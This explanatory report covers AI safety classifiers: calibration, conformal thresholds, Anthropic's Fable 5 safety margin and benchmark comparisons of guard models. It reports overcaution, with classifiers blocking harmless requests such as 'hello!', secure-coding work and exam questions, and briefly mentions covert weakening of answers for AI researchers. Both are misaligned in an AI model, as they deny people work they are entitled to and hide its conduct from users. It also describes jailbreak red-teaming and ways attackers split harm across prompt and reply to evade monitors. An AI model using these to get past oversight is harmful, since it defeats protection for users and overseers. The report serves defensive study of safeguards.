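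Liu and colleagues tried to correct the classifiers' confidence after training, but none of the methods worked in every case. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw outputs by a number T before converting them to probabilities, and a T above 1 pulls extreme probabilities towards the middle. It keeps the scores in the same order, so it can't make a classifier better at telling harmful from harmless. It cut one model's average error on replies from 17.8% to 14.6%, but raised MD-Judge's from 11.4% to 14.5%. Another method estimates the model's bias from a blank input and corrects for it. This helped most of the models on prompts, but made WildGuard much worse, with an ECE of 24.1%.

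In September 2026, Lek and colleagues reported better calibration with a different design, LLaDA-Guard. Most guards read a text and predict a label, whereas LLaDA-Guard hides parts of the text and measures how well it can reconstruct them, first assuming that the text is safe and then that it is unsafe. It chooses the label that gives the better reconstruction. Because every word contributes to the score, a single alarming phrase should have less influence. LLaDA-Guard had an average ECE of 8.75%, against 13.84% for Qwen3Guard, and made fewer errors with more than 90% confidence than the other top classifiers did. These figures come from the model's own developers. Most of their datasets also appear in the tests by Liu and colleagues, but those tests included others, such as HarmBench, so comparing the two sets of averages doesn't show how much guards in general have improved.

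The same tests show how much a badly placed threshold can weaken a classifier. On a set of replies labelled for safety, the smallest ShieldGemma model scored 90.9 out of 100 on a measure that averages over all thresholds, but its F1 score at the standard threshold of 0.5 was 26.2. The model ranked harmful replies well above harmless ones, but it probably gave most of the harmful ones scores below 0.5.

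Good calibration on a benchmark also doesn't carry over to live traffic, because the base rate is different. LLaDA-Guard's conversion from a likelihood ratio to a probability assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common, so a score of 0.99 means the text is 99 times as probable among unsafe messages as among safe ones. If only one message in 10,000 is harmful, the odds that this one is harmful are 99 × 1/9,999, or a probability of about 1%. The score would have to be 0.9999 for the probability to reach 50%. An operator who knows the base rate can make this correction, but estimating that rate requires finding the rare harmful messages, including those the classifier missed.

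### Setting a threshold from harmless traffic

An operator can also set a threshold without treating the score as a probability. Bista and colleagues use a statistical method called conformal prediction. The operator collects n messages that people have confirmed as harmless and scores them with the finished classifier. Each new message then gets a p-value:

p-value = (1 + number of harmless examples that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

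The operator chooses a target false positive rate α and intervenes when the p-value is α or lower. With 2,000 examples and a target of 1%, the system flags a message only if 19 or fewer of the examples score at least as high as the message does. The p-value describes how unusual the score would be for a harmless message, not the probability that the message is harmful.

If new harmless messages come from the same source as the examples, the chance of flagging one is at most α. This condition, called exchangeability, means that every ordering of the old and new messages is equally probable. A new harmless message is then equally likely to have any rank among the 2,001 scores, so its chance of landing in the top 20 is just under 1%. Tied scores can only lower the chance of flagging it. The guarantee holds for any classifier, even an overconfident one.

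A very low false positive rate requires many examples of harmless messages, because the smallest possible p-value with n examples is 1 / (n + 1). For a rate of 0.01%, the operator needs at least 9,999 examples, and with exactly that many, the system flags only messages that score higher than all of them.

The guarantee covers only false positives, and meeting it may lower recall. In an experiment with public email collections, Bista and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 for the probability that each email was phishing. They chose a threshold on one set of emails to keep false positives at or below 1%, but on new emails the rate was 4.0%. The conformal threshold reduced this to 0.8%, while recall fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. With GPT-4o, recall fell from 88.7% to 56.4%, which they considered too low to use. Both models gave only 10 or 11 distinct scores, so the threshold could move only in large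 steps. Averaging three runs of GPT-4o produced 105 distinct scores and raised its recall to 73.2%, with false positives at 0.5%.

The guarantee no longer holds when the harmless traffic changes. Bista and colleagues give α + ε as the new upper bound, where ε is the total variation distance between the old and new traffic (the largest difference between their probabilities for any event). Suppose the target is 0.1%, and security students then join a service and send 1% of its harmless messages. If the classifier flags everything they write, the false positive rate rises to about 1.1%, eleven times the target. Monitoring may reveal such a shift, but the operator needs new examples to restore the guarantee and must also recalibrate after every update to the classifier.

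Even without a shift, the examples may be unrepresentative. If an operator treats everything the old filter let through as confirmed harmless, the examples leave out the harmless messages that the filter wrongly stopped. The guarantee also applies to harmless messages overall, not to those from biologists or any other particular group, so the overall rate of wrongful blocking can stay at 0.1% even if the filter blocks every harmless message from one small group.

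### The safety margin

Conformal thresholds limit how many harmless requests an operator blocks. With Fable 5, launched on June 9, 2026, Anthropic gave priority to catching harmful requests. It used a safety margin, which is a band of probably harmless requests that a developer blocks on purpose to miss fewer harmful ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the margin was "much larger than in any prior launch", and that a request has to look very clearly safe to avoid triggering the classifiers.

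The margin also protects against jailbreaks. An attacker whose wording gets slightly past the classifier may reach only requests within the margin, which are unlikely to be harmful. The attacker has to get much further past the boundary to reach dangerous material.

Anthropic wrote in its launch post that the safeguards triggered "on average, in less than 5% of sessions". This figure includes correct blocks as well as mistaken ones, and it counts sessions, which can contain one message or hundreds, so it is not a false positive rate. But if the true figure was close to 5%, most of the affected sessions must have been harmless, unless several users in every hundred were attempting something dangerous. *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not immediately answer a request for more exact numbers.

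The company widened its blocking again at the end of June, before restoring access to Fable 5, which had been suspended under US export controls. It had trained a new classifier to stop a jailbreak reported by Amazon researchers. The classifier blocked that technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Users soon complained that the filters were blocking many software development tasks, according to *Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5*.

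### What Fable 5 blocked in June 2026

Security researchers were among the first to object. In TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026), Valentina Palmiotti of IBM X-Force said Fable rejected anything even loosely related to security, including a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche of the security startup Tolmo said asking for secure code was enough to get a user "downgraded" to the older Opus 4.8. Both requests are ordinary defensive work, and Anthropic's categories, published a month later, list secure coding as benign.

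People who audit smart contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency, had the same trouble. Protos' *Anthropic’s new model refuses to find smart contract vulnerabilities* quotes Joseph Delong, a chief executive, as saying that Fable wouldn't even look at his code. These requests were closer to what the safeguards were meant to block, since an audit that finds a flaw for the contract's owner would also find it for a thief.

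Other blocked requests had nothing to do with security:

- Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that the classifier fired on the first turn of essentially every session on his account, including one in which he had typed only "hello!".
- The immunologist Derya Unutmaz said that the word "cancer" triggered it.
- Another user couldn't get help editing a résumé for a job as a security architect.
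- "What is protein?" caused a downgrade when a writer tried it for Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, though Fable answered the same question normally by the time the article appeared.

The blocked greeting is the strangest case. If the word alone had triggered the block, nearly every user would have had the problem. Protos mentions a biologist and a genetics blogger who also couldn't greet the model, so something else in the input or attached to the account probably contributed. Whatever the cause, Famulare's repeated blocks are another example of clustered errors.

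Complaints on social media don't show how common a problem is, because people rarely post about a request that worked. The exam-question test at least counted both blocked and answered questions. Besides the 15 biology questions, the safeguards blocked 9 of 15 on college chemistry, 8 of 15 on college medicine and 11 of 15 on virology. One blocked question was about what happens to a giraffe population when a change in the environment favours tall animals. Opus 4.8, the control, answered all 120 questions.

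The test also casts doubt on Suiche's view that the filter was "keyword based" and reacted to any cybersecurity vocabulary, because the filter blocked none of the 15 computer-security questions. It may have reacted to practical tasks and code rather than the subject. But 15 multiple-choice questions is a small sample, and Anthropic could have changed the classifier between Suiche's experience and the test.

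Whether these blocks were errors depends on the policy they are judged against. Anthropic had announced that most biology and chemistry requests would go to Opus 4.8 for the time being, so blocking the giraffe question was roughly what the company intended. It was a false positive only in the sense that the question was harmless. No policy would justify blocking "hello!", and a developer can fix errors like that without giving up any protection. To answer the giraffe question, a developer has to either narrow the margin or train a classifier that can recognise schoolwork, as Anthropic did for biology that August.

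### The argument over the cost

In its August post on biology, Anthropic defended a wide margin on the grounds that misuse could be catastrophic and that the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while it improved the safeguards. Most users are better off with a wide margin than with that delay. A programmer gets Fable 5 sooner, and a biologist can still use the older model for biology, as they would have during the delay. Because a blocked user gets an answer from a capable older model, c in the cost rule is also smaller than it would be with a plain refusal, which justifies a lower threshold.

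Some who complained accepted this reasoning. Suiche told TechCrunch that it was better to catch too many people at such a release and relax the guardrails later. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" and hoped the company would tune them over time.

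However, knowing that a harm would be catastrophic is not enough to decide how wide the margin should be. If the loss L is 9,999 times the cost c, the operator should, under the rule, block any message with more than a 0.01% chance of harm. In the example of 100 harmful exchanges in a million, that is the average chance for all messages before the classifier reads them. With a slightly larger loss, the operator would block a message it knew nothing about. L therefore has to measure the harm that a block prevents, which is less than the total harm if the attacker can get the same help elsewhere.

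Some evidence suggests that attackers can often get the same help from other models. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (2026) describes a Prague company that used a much smaller model, with better software around it, to reproduce the few of Anthropic's cybersecurity results that outsiders could verify. Anthropic reviewed the Amazon report and found that several less capable models could identify the same software weaknesses as Fable 5. Anthropic cited this to show that the jailbreak had exposed nothing unique to Fable. It also means that blocking those particular requests kept little from an attacker. The case for blocking is stronger for tasks that only the most capable models can do, such as combining several weaknesses into a complete attack.

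Meanwhile, defenders can't do work they could have done with the better model. Anthropic gives selected organisations access to Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, and security professionals can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for looser limits on Claude. Both arrangements require approval, so they don't help an independent auditor who hasn't been approved and needs an answer today.

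Benchmarks give a rough idea of how much ability users lose. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, from DeepLearning.AI, the safeguards cut Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%. The loss was much smaller on Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks, where Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself and 22.0% overall. As with the exam questions, the loss was mainly in particular subjects.

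The margin may also reduce trust in Anthropic, although the angriest reactions that June were about a different safeguard. Nathan Lambert, a researcher on open models, called it "appalling" that Anthropic would secretly weaken Fable's answers to people doing advanced AI research, and the company soon made that safeguard visible. Users can at least see when the cybersecurity and biology classifiers fire. But Goldman quotes Anthropic's warning that false positives might increase while it refined the classifiers, so a task that worked one day might not work the next.

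Users who lose patience can switch to a model with fewer guardrails. The founder of Abliteration.ai told Claburn that people wouldn't accept such control over their information in the long run, though his company makes its money by removing guardrails. When a harmless user leaves, Anthropic loses a customer and the user may lose the best tool for the job. Anthropic also loses the chance to spot attackers in its logs if they switch, but the margin still reduces the help they get if their next model is less capable. The margin's benefit depends on how many harmful requests fall within it, and Anthropic doesn't give that number in its post on the relaunch.

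## What benchmark scores show about guard models

Operators choosing a guard model rarely have a labelled sample of their own traffic, so they have to rely on published scores. A benchmark score measures how often a guard's verdicts match the labels on one collection of texts. It is good evidence of how the guard performs on similar texts under a similar policy, but benchmark texts often differ greatly from what people ordinarily type to an assistant.

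### Fourteen guards on one test

The May 2026 comparison by Harsh and colleagues covers eight kinds of content: violence, hate speech, suicide and self-harm, sexual content, harassment, profanity, threats and health misinformation. Its 79,331 texts came from four public datasets. HarmBench (103 texts) and StrongREJECT (154) supplied only harmful requests, and BeaverTails supplied 11,553 texts that people had labelled harmful. The other 85%, including every safe text, came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of naturally occurring text. The researchers labelled those texts with Perspective, Jigsaw's older toxicity classifier, and counted a text as unsafe if it scored above 0.5 on any of seven kinds of toxicity. They removed material on cybercrime, weapons, financial crime and privacy, so the results don't apply to those subjects.

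Eight of the 14 guards show the spread:

| Guard | Weights | Recall | Precision | Safe texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (strict mode) | 4 billion | 84.0% | 68.8% | 46% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard (Nvidia) | 8 billion | 77.3% | 74.9% | 31% |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 73.8% | 72.9% | 33% |
| Granite Guardian | 8 billion | 68.8% | 76.8% | 25% |
| ShieldGemma | 2 billion | 45.5% | 82.2% | 12% |
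| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 33.3% | 78.5% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 billion | 24.9% | 80.7% | 7% |
| MetaHateBERT | 110 million | 15.8% | 65.4% | 10% |

The false positive rates in the last column follow from the recall, the precision and the mix of labels. The paper's error chart gives higher rates for several guards, but those rates are inconsistent with the paper's own precision and accuracy figures.

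Llama Guard 4's average recall was only 33%, mostly because of one dataset, RealToxicityPrompts, where it caught 22% of the harmful texts. It caught 92% in HarmBench and 93% in StrongREJECT, but only 12% in the profanity category. A guard meant to stop dangerous requests may be designed to allow swearing, so the average is of little use to an operator who wants to block instructions for violence.

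Harsh and colleagues report a slightly positive correlation between size and performance (r = 0.21), though they call it an "inverse correlation". With only 14 models, it is indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.48). The models also differ in maker, training data and policy, any of which could hide an effect of size, so comparisons within one family are more informative. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, collect published F1 scores on WildGuardMix, the dataset built for WildGuard. Llama Guard 3 scores 47.2 with 1 billion weights and 76.8 with 8 billion. GuardReasoner, which writes out an analysis before its verdict, scores 87.5 and 89.0 at the same sizes. So size can matter a lot or hardly at all, depending on how the developer trained the guard.

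A guard's score also depends on how testers run it. Harsh and colleagues gave GuardReasoner a simplified prompt that asked for a one-word answer, so its recall of 51.1% may be lower than it would be with its usual analysis.

### Does recall matter most?

Harsh and colleagues rank the guards by recall because, they argue, missing harmful content is riskier than flagging safe content. But a program that flagged every text would be useless as a guard and still rank first on recall alone, with a score of 100%. Because 54.7% of the test texts are unsafe, its F1 score would be about 71%, higher than those of eight of the 14 guards.

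A guard can also rank high on recall just by flagging more text, so it is fairer to compare guards at the same false positive rate. Qwen3Guard in loose mode and gpt-oss-safeguard both flag about 7% of the safe texts, but Qwen3Guard catches 47% of the unsafe ones and gpt-oss-safeguard catches 25%. Qwen3Guard therefore separates safe from unsafe texts better on this test. However, its first place in the ranking depends on strict mode, and in loose mode it would rank tenth.

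The comparison between Qwen3Guard and Nemotron is closer. Qwen3Guard caught about 2,900 more unsafe texts than Nemotron and wrongly flagged about 5,300 more safe ones, a tradeoff many operators would accept. But if only one message in 10,000 were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, Qwen3Guard would wrongly flag about 22,000 more safe messages for each additional harmful one it caught. The false-flag rates would be lower on everyday messages, since the safe texts in this test include many that Perspective scored just below the cutoff. Still, prioritizing recall makes more sense for a first filter than for a guard that blocks users.

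Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* weights the two errors more equally. The company, which compares AI models, ran the tests in partnership with Nvidia, which markets guard models and has several in the comparison. Artificial Analysis says it conducted the analysis independently. It tested specialist guards, OpenAI's moderation service, and two general gpt-oss models prompted to act as classifiers.

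Artificial Analysis's headline score is the average F1 on three datasets: 1,699 prompts from WildGuard's test set, 5,083 from ToxicChat and 450 from XSTest. The datasets count equally, so an XSTest prompt has about 11 times the weight of a ToxicChat prompt, even though only ToxicChat consists of real user messages. Some guards, such as gpt-oss-safeguard and ShieldGemma, read a written policy. Artificial Analysis had to write that policy, so these guards' scores depend partly on its wording.

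Artificial Analysis measured delay on 450 prompts, sent one at a time. It ran the open models on the same class of Nvidia processor but reached OpenAI's service over the internet, so the delays aren't directly comparable. It concludes that no single guard is best. For consumer chat and creative tools, it recommends a guard that avoids flagging safe content, even if it misses a few unsafe cases. For clinical tools and child safety, it prioritizes recall. This advice is more useful than a single ranking because it takes into account how much each kind of error matters to the operator.

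### Alarming words in harmless sentences

A student who asks "How can I not bomb the test at school?" wants to pass an exam. A guard that reacts to the word "bomb" without its context will flag the question. XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues introduced in 2023, has 250 safe prompts of this kind and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. Islam and colleagues report results for two guards of their own, ARBITER and LR-Guard, and for two versions of Llama Guard, whose scores they took from earlier work:

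| Guard | Safe prompts flagged | Unsafe prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion weights) | 8 (3.2%) | 40 (20%) |
| LR-Guard | 10 (4.0%) | 9 (4.5%) |
| ARBITER | 12 (4.8%) | 6 (3.0%) |
| Llama Guard 4 | 17 (6.8%) | 45 (22.5%) |

The counts for Llama Guard are calculated from its precision and recall. LR-Guard and ARBITER differ by only two of the 250 safe prompts, too few to show which is better. Developers also train guards to avoid this kind of error. For example, the training data in *Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026) includes harmless texts with alarming vocabulary. A guard with a low error rate can therefore handle familiar wordplay, but may still fail on alarming words in other settings.

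Some guard models flag harmless prompts more often when the prompts contain several suspicious words instead of one. Lek and colleagues tested guards on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that contain words typical of prompt injection (text that tries to override an assistant's instructions). Granite Guardian flagged 1.8% of prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from zero to 3.5%, which was only four prompts. ShieldGemma flagged none of the prompts.

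*HE-Guardrail* (2026) provides the best figure for everyday requests. It ran Llama Guard on 805 prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions for testing assistants. Llama Guard flagged 11 of them, or 1.4%, which is lower than its rates on XSTest.

Specialised subjects can produce far higher false-positive rates. *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) tested Chinese questions about law and compliance, such as whether posting radical slogans abroad breaks a particular article of the criminal code. Someone asking this probably wants to stay within the law, but the question has to name the offence. Of 238 harmless questions, a general decision model called Laya flagged 85 (35.7%), and another, CLM-8B, flagged 215 (90.3%). Neither had been adapted to the subject, and neither is a dedicated guard like Llama Guard, so these rates don't describe guard models in general.

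After training on similar questions, Laya flagged one of the 238, but its accuracy on a broader Chinese safety test fell from 60.3% to 56.8%. Adding 458 general examples to the training raised the broader score to 65.1%, which is still worse than the 67.0% a program would have scored by calling every question safe. Chen's result shows that training can remove false flags in one narrow field, but not that the resulting model is a good general guard.

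Guards for images, audio and video also react to superficial cues in the text. *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 183,977 samples, pairs harmless images and recordings with instructions copied from known attacks, such as a request to list the steps of the activity shown, which is harmless if the picture is. The 15 models tested, which included general assistants as well as guards, wrongly flagged an average of 46% of harmless samples with images, 39% with video and 29% with audio. Rates varied widely between models; on images, the smaller OmniGuard flagged 2% and MultiGuard flagged 84%.

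Wang and colleagues then replaced the content with blank images, silence or repeated placeholder words. MultiGuard flagged 90% of the placeholder texts. It also had the highest average score for catching attacks, at 95.2 out of 100, and it passed most ordinary harmless questions. An operator who saw only those last two results would not know that MultiGuard's verdicts could depend so little on the content.

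### Languages, dialects and the people a message mentions

A guard's English score may not hold in other languages. Stepanov and Smechov tested 11 guards on WildGuard's prompts and on PolyGuardPrompts, a set in 17 languages that builds on the WildGuard data. They report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe classes. The score of their smallest English classifier, Opir-edge, fell from 0.90 to 0.52, close to guessing. WildGuard fell from 0.90 to 0.81, while Qwen3Guard stayed at 0.91. PolyGuard, trained in the same 17 languages, also showed no loss. Part of Opir-edge's drop may come from an inflated English score, since its training data included WildGuard material. An average over 17 languages can also hide a language in which a guard fails badly.

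Stepanov and Smechov produced their multilingual training data by machine translation into 23 languages, which doesn't capture everything about how people write. They warn that performance may vary with dialect, cultural context and code-switching (mixing languages in one message), but their results don't measure those differences. An operator could measure them by rewriting the same harmless messages in several dialects, or by changing only the ethnic or religious group the messages mention, and comparing the false positive rates.

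The labels can also be biased against particular groups. If Perspective gave a harmless sentence about some group a high toxicity score, the test by Harsh and colleagues would count the sentence as unsafe, and a guard that made the same error would score better than one that correctly let it through.

### Why a high score may not hold in use

Much of a guard's score can come from training on data that resembles the test data. Islam and colleagues trained LR-Guard separately on three datasets and tested each version on all three. The version trained on WildGuardMix flagged 6.1% of the harmless prompts in WildGuardMix but 40.1% of those in AEGIS2.0, an Nvidia dataset. The version trained on ToxicChat caught 85.4% of the harmful prompts in ToxicChat but only 62.6% of those in WildGuardMix. Training and test prompts from the same dataset were different but shared sources, style and labelling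 rules. Sometimes the training and test files contain the same prompts. Chen found 28 violating prompts in both and removed them before the main test.

Differences in policy probably account for part of the gap between datasets, because a guard can't match labels that follow rules it never learned. Harsh and colleagues show the effect of the labeling rule by varying the Perspective score above which they call a text unsafe. Raising this cutoff from 0.3 to 0.7 reduced the share of the test set labeled unsafe from 90.6% to 24.4%, and Qwen3Guard's precision fell from 96.5% to 33.8%, even though its verdicts stayed the same.

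ShieldGemma's results also depend on the benchmark. In the 14-model comparison, the 2-billion-weight version missed more than half of the unsafe texts but flagged few safe ones. *TRACE* (2026), which tested 18 guards on prompts, reasoning and final answers from reasoning models, found that the ShieldGemma models blocked safe content much more often than they missed unsafe content. Differences in model size and settings may explain some of this. But an operator who read only one of the papers could move the blocking threshold in the wrong direction.

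The high share of harmful prompts in a typical test set also inflates precision, as LR-Guard's results show. The version trained on WildGuardMix had slightly higher recall on ToxicChat than on WildGuardMix (90.6% versus 86.6%) and a slightly lower false positive rate (5.3% versus 6.1%). Yet its precision fell from 91.7% on WildGuardMix to 56.6% on ToxicChat, because about 44% of WildGuardMix prompts are harmful, compared with 7% in ToxicChat.

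Finally, both the 14-model comparison and Artificial Analysis scored single prompts, while people talk to assistants in conversations. "How much would I need?" could follow a question about paint or about poison, so it has no meaningful label in a test of isolated prompts. Artificial Analysis left the assistant's reply blank even for guards designed to read one, and it calls for future tests that cover multi-turn conversations and the actions of AI agents.

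### Small classifiers and reasoning guards

Llama Guard and similar models write their verdict as text, one token at a time. An encoder reads the whole message at once and outputs scores for a set of labels, so it can be much smaller and faster. Stepanov and Smechov compared their encoders with larger guards on 12 datasets and on messages of 1,024 tokens:

| Guard | Type | Average macro F1 | Typical delay |
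|---|---|---|---|
| Opir-edge | Encoder | 0.62 | 9 ms |
| Opir-multitask-large | Encoder | 0.80 | 26 ms |
| Qwen3Guard | Language model | 0.75 | 91 ms |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | Language model | 0.81 | 98 ms |
| WildGuard | Language model | 0.76 | 243 ms |
| PolyGuard | Language model | 0.79 | 309 ms |

The larger encoder almost ties with Nemotron at about a quarter of the delay. But the developers trained it partly on Aegis and WildGuard data, and four of the 12 tests come from those families. On the other eight, Nemotron scores 0.79 and the encoder 0.76. The encoder scored 0.98 on WildGuard's prompts even though human annotators agreed only moderately on which of them were harmful, which probably means it had learned the dataset's labelling habits.

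LEG, another small classifier, shows a similar weakness on datasets it wasn't trained on. Islam and Surdeanu's *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports that LEG scored an F1 of 92.9 on XSTest, ahead of Llama Guard 2 and 3. Islam and colleagues also compared it with ARBITER, a reasoning guard from *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026). ARBITER writes out the strongest harmless reading of a prompt, then the strongest harmful one, and compares them. When they tested each version of the two guards on the dataset it was trained on, the larger LEG trailed ARBITER by an average of 1.6 points of F1. On the other datasets, it trailed by 3.4 points. The small classifier therefore works best when it can be trained on examples from the operator's own service.

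ARBITER writes out an analysis before it gives a verdict. This took an average of 9.4 seconds for one prompt, too long for a check on every message before the assistant replies. LR-Guard took 0.07 seconds. When both guards processed 50 prompts at a time, the gap narrowed to 0.56 seconds per prompt for ARBITER and 0.02 for LR-Guard. LR-Guard is faster because it processes 32 extra tokens together in one pass instead of writing an analysis. Its developers trained it to use those tokens to imitate ARBITER's internal computation. LR-Guard's F1 on WildGuardMix was 88.9, against 89.1 for ARBITER.

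LR-Guard can also write an explanation after giving its verdict, but a human judge who read 100 of these explanations found that only 85 reached the same conclusion as the verdict. Like other guards with a fixed policy, LR-Guard would probably need retraining if the policy changed.

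## Classifiers that read the whole exchange and the model's internal state

Most of the guards in those benchmarks judged a single piece of text. In a live conversation, the operator has the prompt, the reply and the activations the model computes while writing. Since 2025, Anthropic has designed its Constitutional Classifiers to use more and more of this information, and has published the overhead and test results for each step.

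In the 2025 system, Sharma and colleagues placed a separate classifier on each side of the model, both trained on examples generated from a constitution. The input classifier judged the prompt. The output classifier judged the reply without the prompt, and gave a new score after every token. That score estimated whether the complete reply would turn out to be harmful, given only the part written so far. Training compared the estimate with the label of the finished reply at every position:

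loss = Σₜ BCE(y, pₜ) + λ × (next-token loss)

Here y is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a harmless one, and pₜ is the score after t tokens. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is −ln pₜ for a harmful reply and −ln(1 − pₜ) for a harmless one, so it grows as the score moves away from the label. The second term, weighted by λ, trains the classifier to keep predicting ordinary text, which stabilises learning. In use, the software stopped the reply as soon as a score passed the threshold.

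The first prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. Anthropic invited outsiders to red-team it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works across most requests in a domain. In an estimated 4,720 hours, none of the 183 active participants found one that got the model to answer all ten test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

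A service that refuses almost half its traffic is impractical, so the team rebuilt the classifiers with a smaller model, more examples of permitted content and new thresholds. In automated tests on chemical weapons, the share of jailbreaks that succeeded fell from 86% without classifiers to 4.4% with them. Running the classifiers required 23.7% more computation. Refusals in a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, an increase that Sharma and colleagues note was not statistically significant.

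Anthropic then opened a guarded model to the public for a week in February 2025. Of the 339 people who tried to break it, four got detailed answers to all eight questions, and one of the four used a universal jailbreak. The demo was easier to attack than a real service because it graded each answer immediately and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

### What each side leaves out

The reply "Two spoonfuls, and stir it in slowly" is harmless if the user asked about sugar in a sauce and alarming if the user asked about slipping a sedative into someone's drink. An output classifier that doesn't receive the question must give the reply the same score in both cases. An input classifier receives the question but not the reply, so it can't tell whether the assistant gave harmful instructions or warned against the harm.

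Running both classifiers doesn't solve this problem, because each still evaluates only one side of the exchange. If the prompt and the reply each look slightly odd on their own, both can score below their thresholds even though together they are plainly harmful.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, also from Anthropic, found that attackers had exploited this weakness in the 2025 design. Some inputs looked innocent until the model began to answer, and some replies made sense only when read with the input. Such disguises also made the model perform worse. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one disguise and to 49.0% under another. The gap between the two worried the researchers because it suggests that a persistent attacker can find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

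They addressed this with an exchange classifier, which judges a reply together with the conversation that produced it. It needed no special training, because the team simply kept running an ordinary input classifier past the end of the prompt and through the reply. This took about 50% more compute, because the old system had used a smaller model for the output and the larger one now had to process everything.

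### Judging a reply as the model writes it

An exchange classifier first scores the prompt alone, and if that score is too high, the user gets no reply. Otherwise the model begins to answer, and the classifier processes the new tokens in small batches, scoring the conversation and the reply so far. It stores its intermediate results for the earlier text, so it doesn't have to reprocess that text with each batch. When a score passes the threshold, the software stops the reply.

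The software that stops a flagged reply can fail even when the classifier is right. During the 2025 red-teaming, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a software error that let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the output classifier had flagged the reply.

Stopping a response quickly doesn't take back what the user has already seen. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) says that monitoring "trades rejection for exposure". A check on the prompt has to refuse on suspicion, while a monitored model can start answering a doubtful question. This helps the many people whose question has a harmless answer, but the user may see the start of a harmful one.

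The length of that opening depends on the guard and the text. *SentGuard* (2026) tested a guard that checks a reply sentence by sentence. The guard stopped unsafe replies after 27% of their tokens on one benchmark and 5% on another.

A guard can stop a reply too early. For *NExT-Guard* (2026), annotators marked the first unsafe token in each of 300 sampled replies, and the researchers compared those marks with where different guards intervened. Two existing guards, Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream and SCM-7B, tended to intervene before anything unsafe had appeared. The researchers, who propose a rival guard, suspect that these two react to keywords. If so, they would also interrupt harmless replies that contain the same words.

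A guard that checks a reply during generation can't see the rest of it, and *FreoStream* (2026) attributes both false alarms and missed harms to this. The guard may flag a history lesson about a massacre because it opens much like a celebration of one, or pass the start of a harmful reply because the first several paragraphs are innocent.

Training labels make the problem worse because they usually describe only the finished reply. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) warns that a classifier trained on such labels may judge complete replies accurately but detect harm late. The paper therefore uses another model to mark where unsafe content begins in each unsafe reply, and trains its own classifier on positions before and after that point.

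### A cheap check before an expensive one

To bring down the cost, Cunningham and colleagues turned to a cascade, a sequence in which a cheap classifier screens everything and passes only suspicious cases to a costlier one. Their first-stage model cost about a third as much to run as the second, and it passed on about 10% of exchanges. If the second stage costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost is

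1/3 + 10% × 1 ≈ 0.43

The cascade uses 43% of the compute the second stage would use if it checked everything, and the first stage accounts for 77% of the cascade's compute (0.33 / 0.43). The measured saving over the earlier exchange classifier was larger, a factor of 5.4, because a newer second-stage model and more efficient software had already cut compute to a third.

The cascade's first stage can flag one exchange in ten because a flag only triggers a second, more careful check.

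However, a harmful exchange that the first stage misses never reaches the second. If the first stage catches 98% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95% of those it receives, the cascade catches about 93%. Improving the second stage cannot raise that figure above 98%. The first threshold therefore has to be low, and the team set it so that the first stage flagged the vast majority of the harmful examples from internal red-teaming.

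The first stage accounted for 77% of the compute, so the next saving had to come from making that stage much lighter, which could remove most of the total. Even if the second stage had used no compute, the total would have fallen by less than a quarter.

### A score from the model's own activations

The cheapest source of evidence is the computation that the assistant does anyway. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations instead of on text. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

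zₜ = w · aₜ + b

pₜ = σ(zₜ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−zₜ))

Here aₜ is the list of activations at token t, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The sum zₜ, called a logit, can be any number. σ turns it into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. Training adjusts only w and b and leaves the assistant unchanged.

For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, the probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A separate language model with 4 billion weights, which is small by current standards, takes about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

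The team trained a probe on the activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 and tested it on about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges. About 1.4% of the attacks got through, fewer than with the cascade's first-stage model and slightly more than with its second-stage model. All three were set to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. Probes that used fewer layers did worse. The all-layer probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers, which makes it better suited to screening than to refusing.

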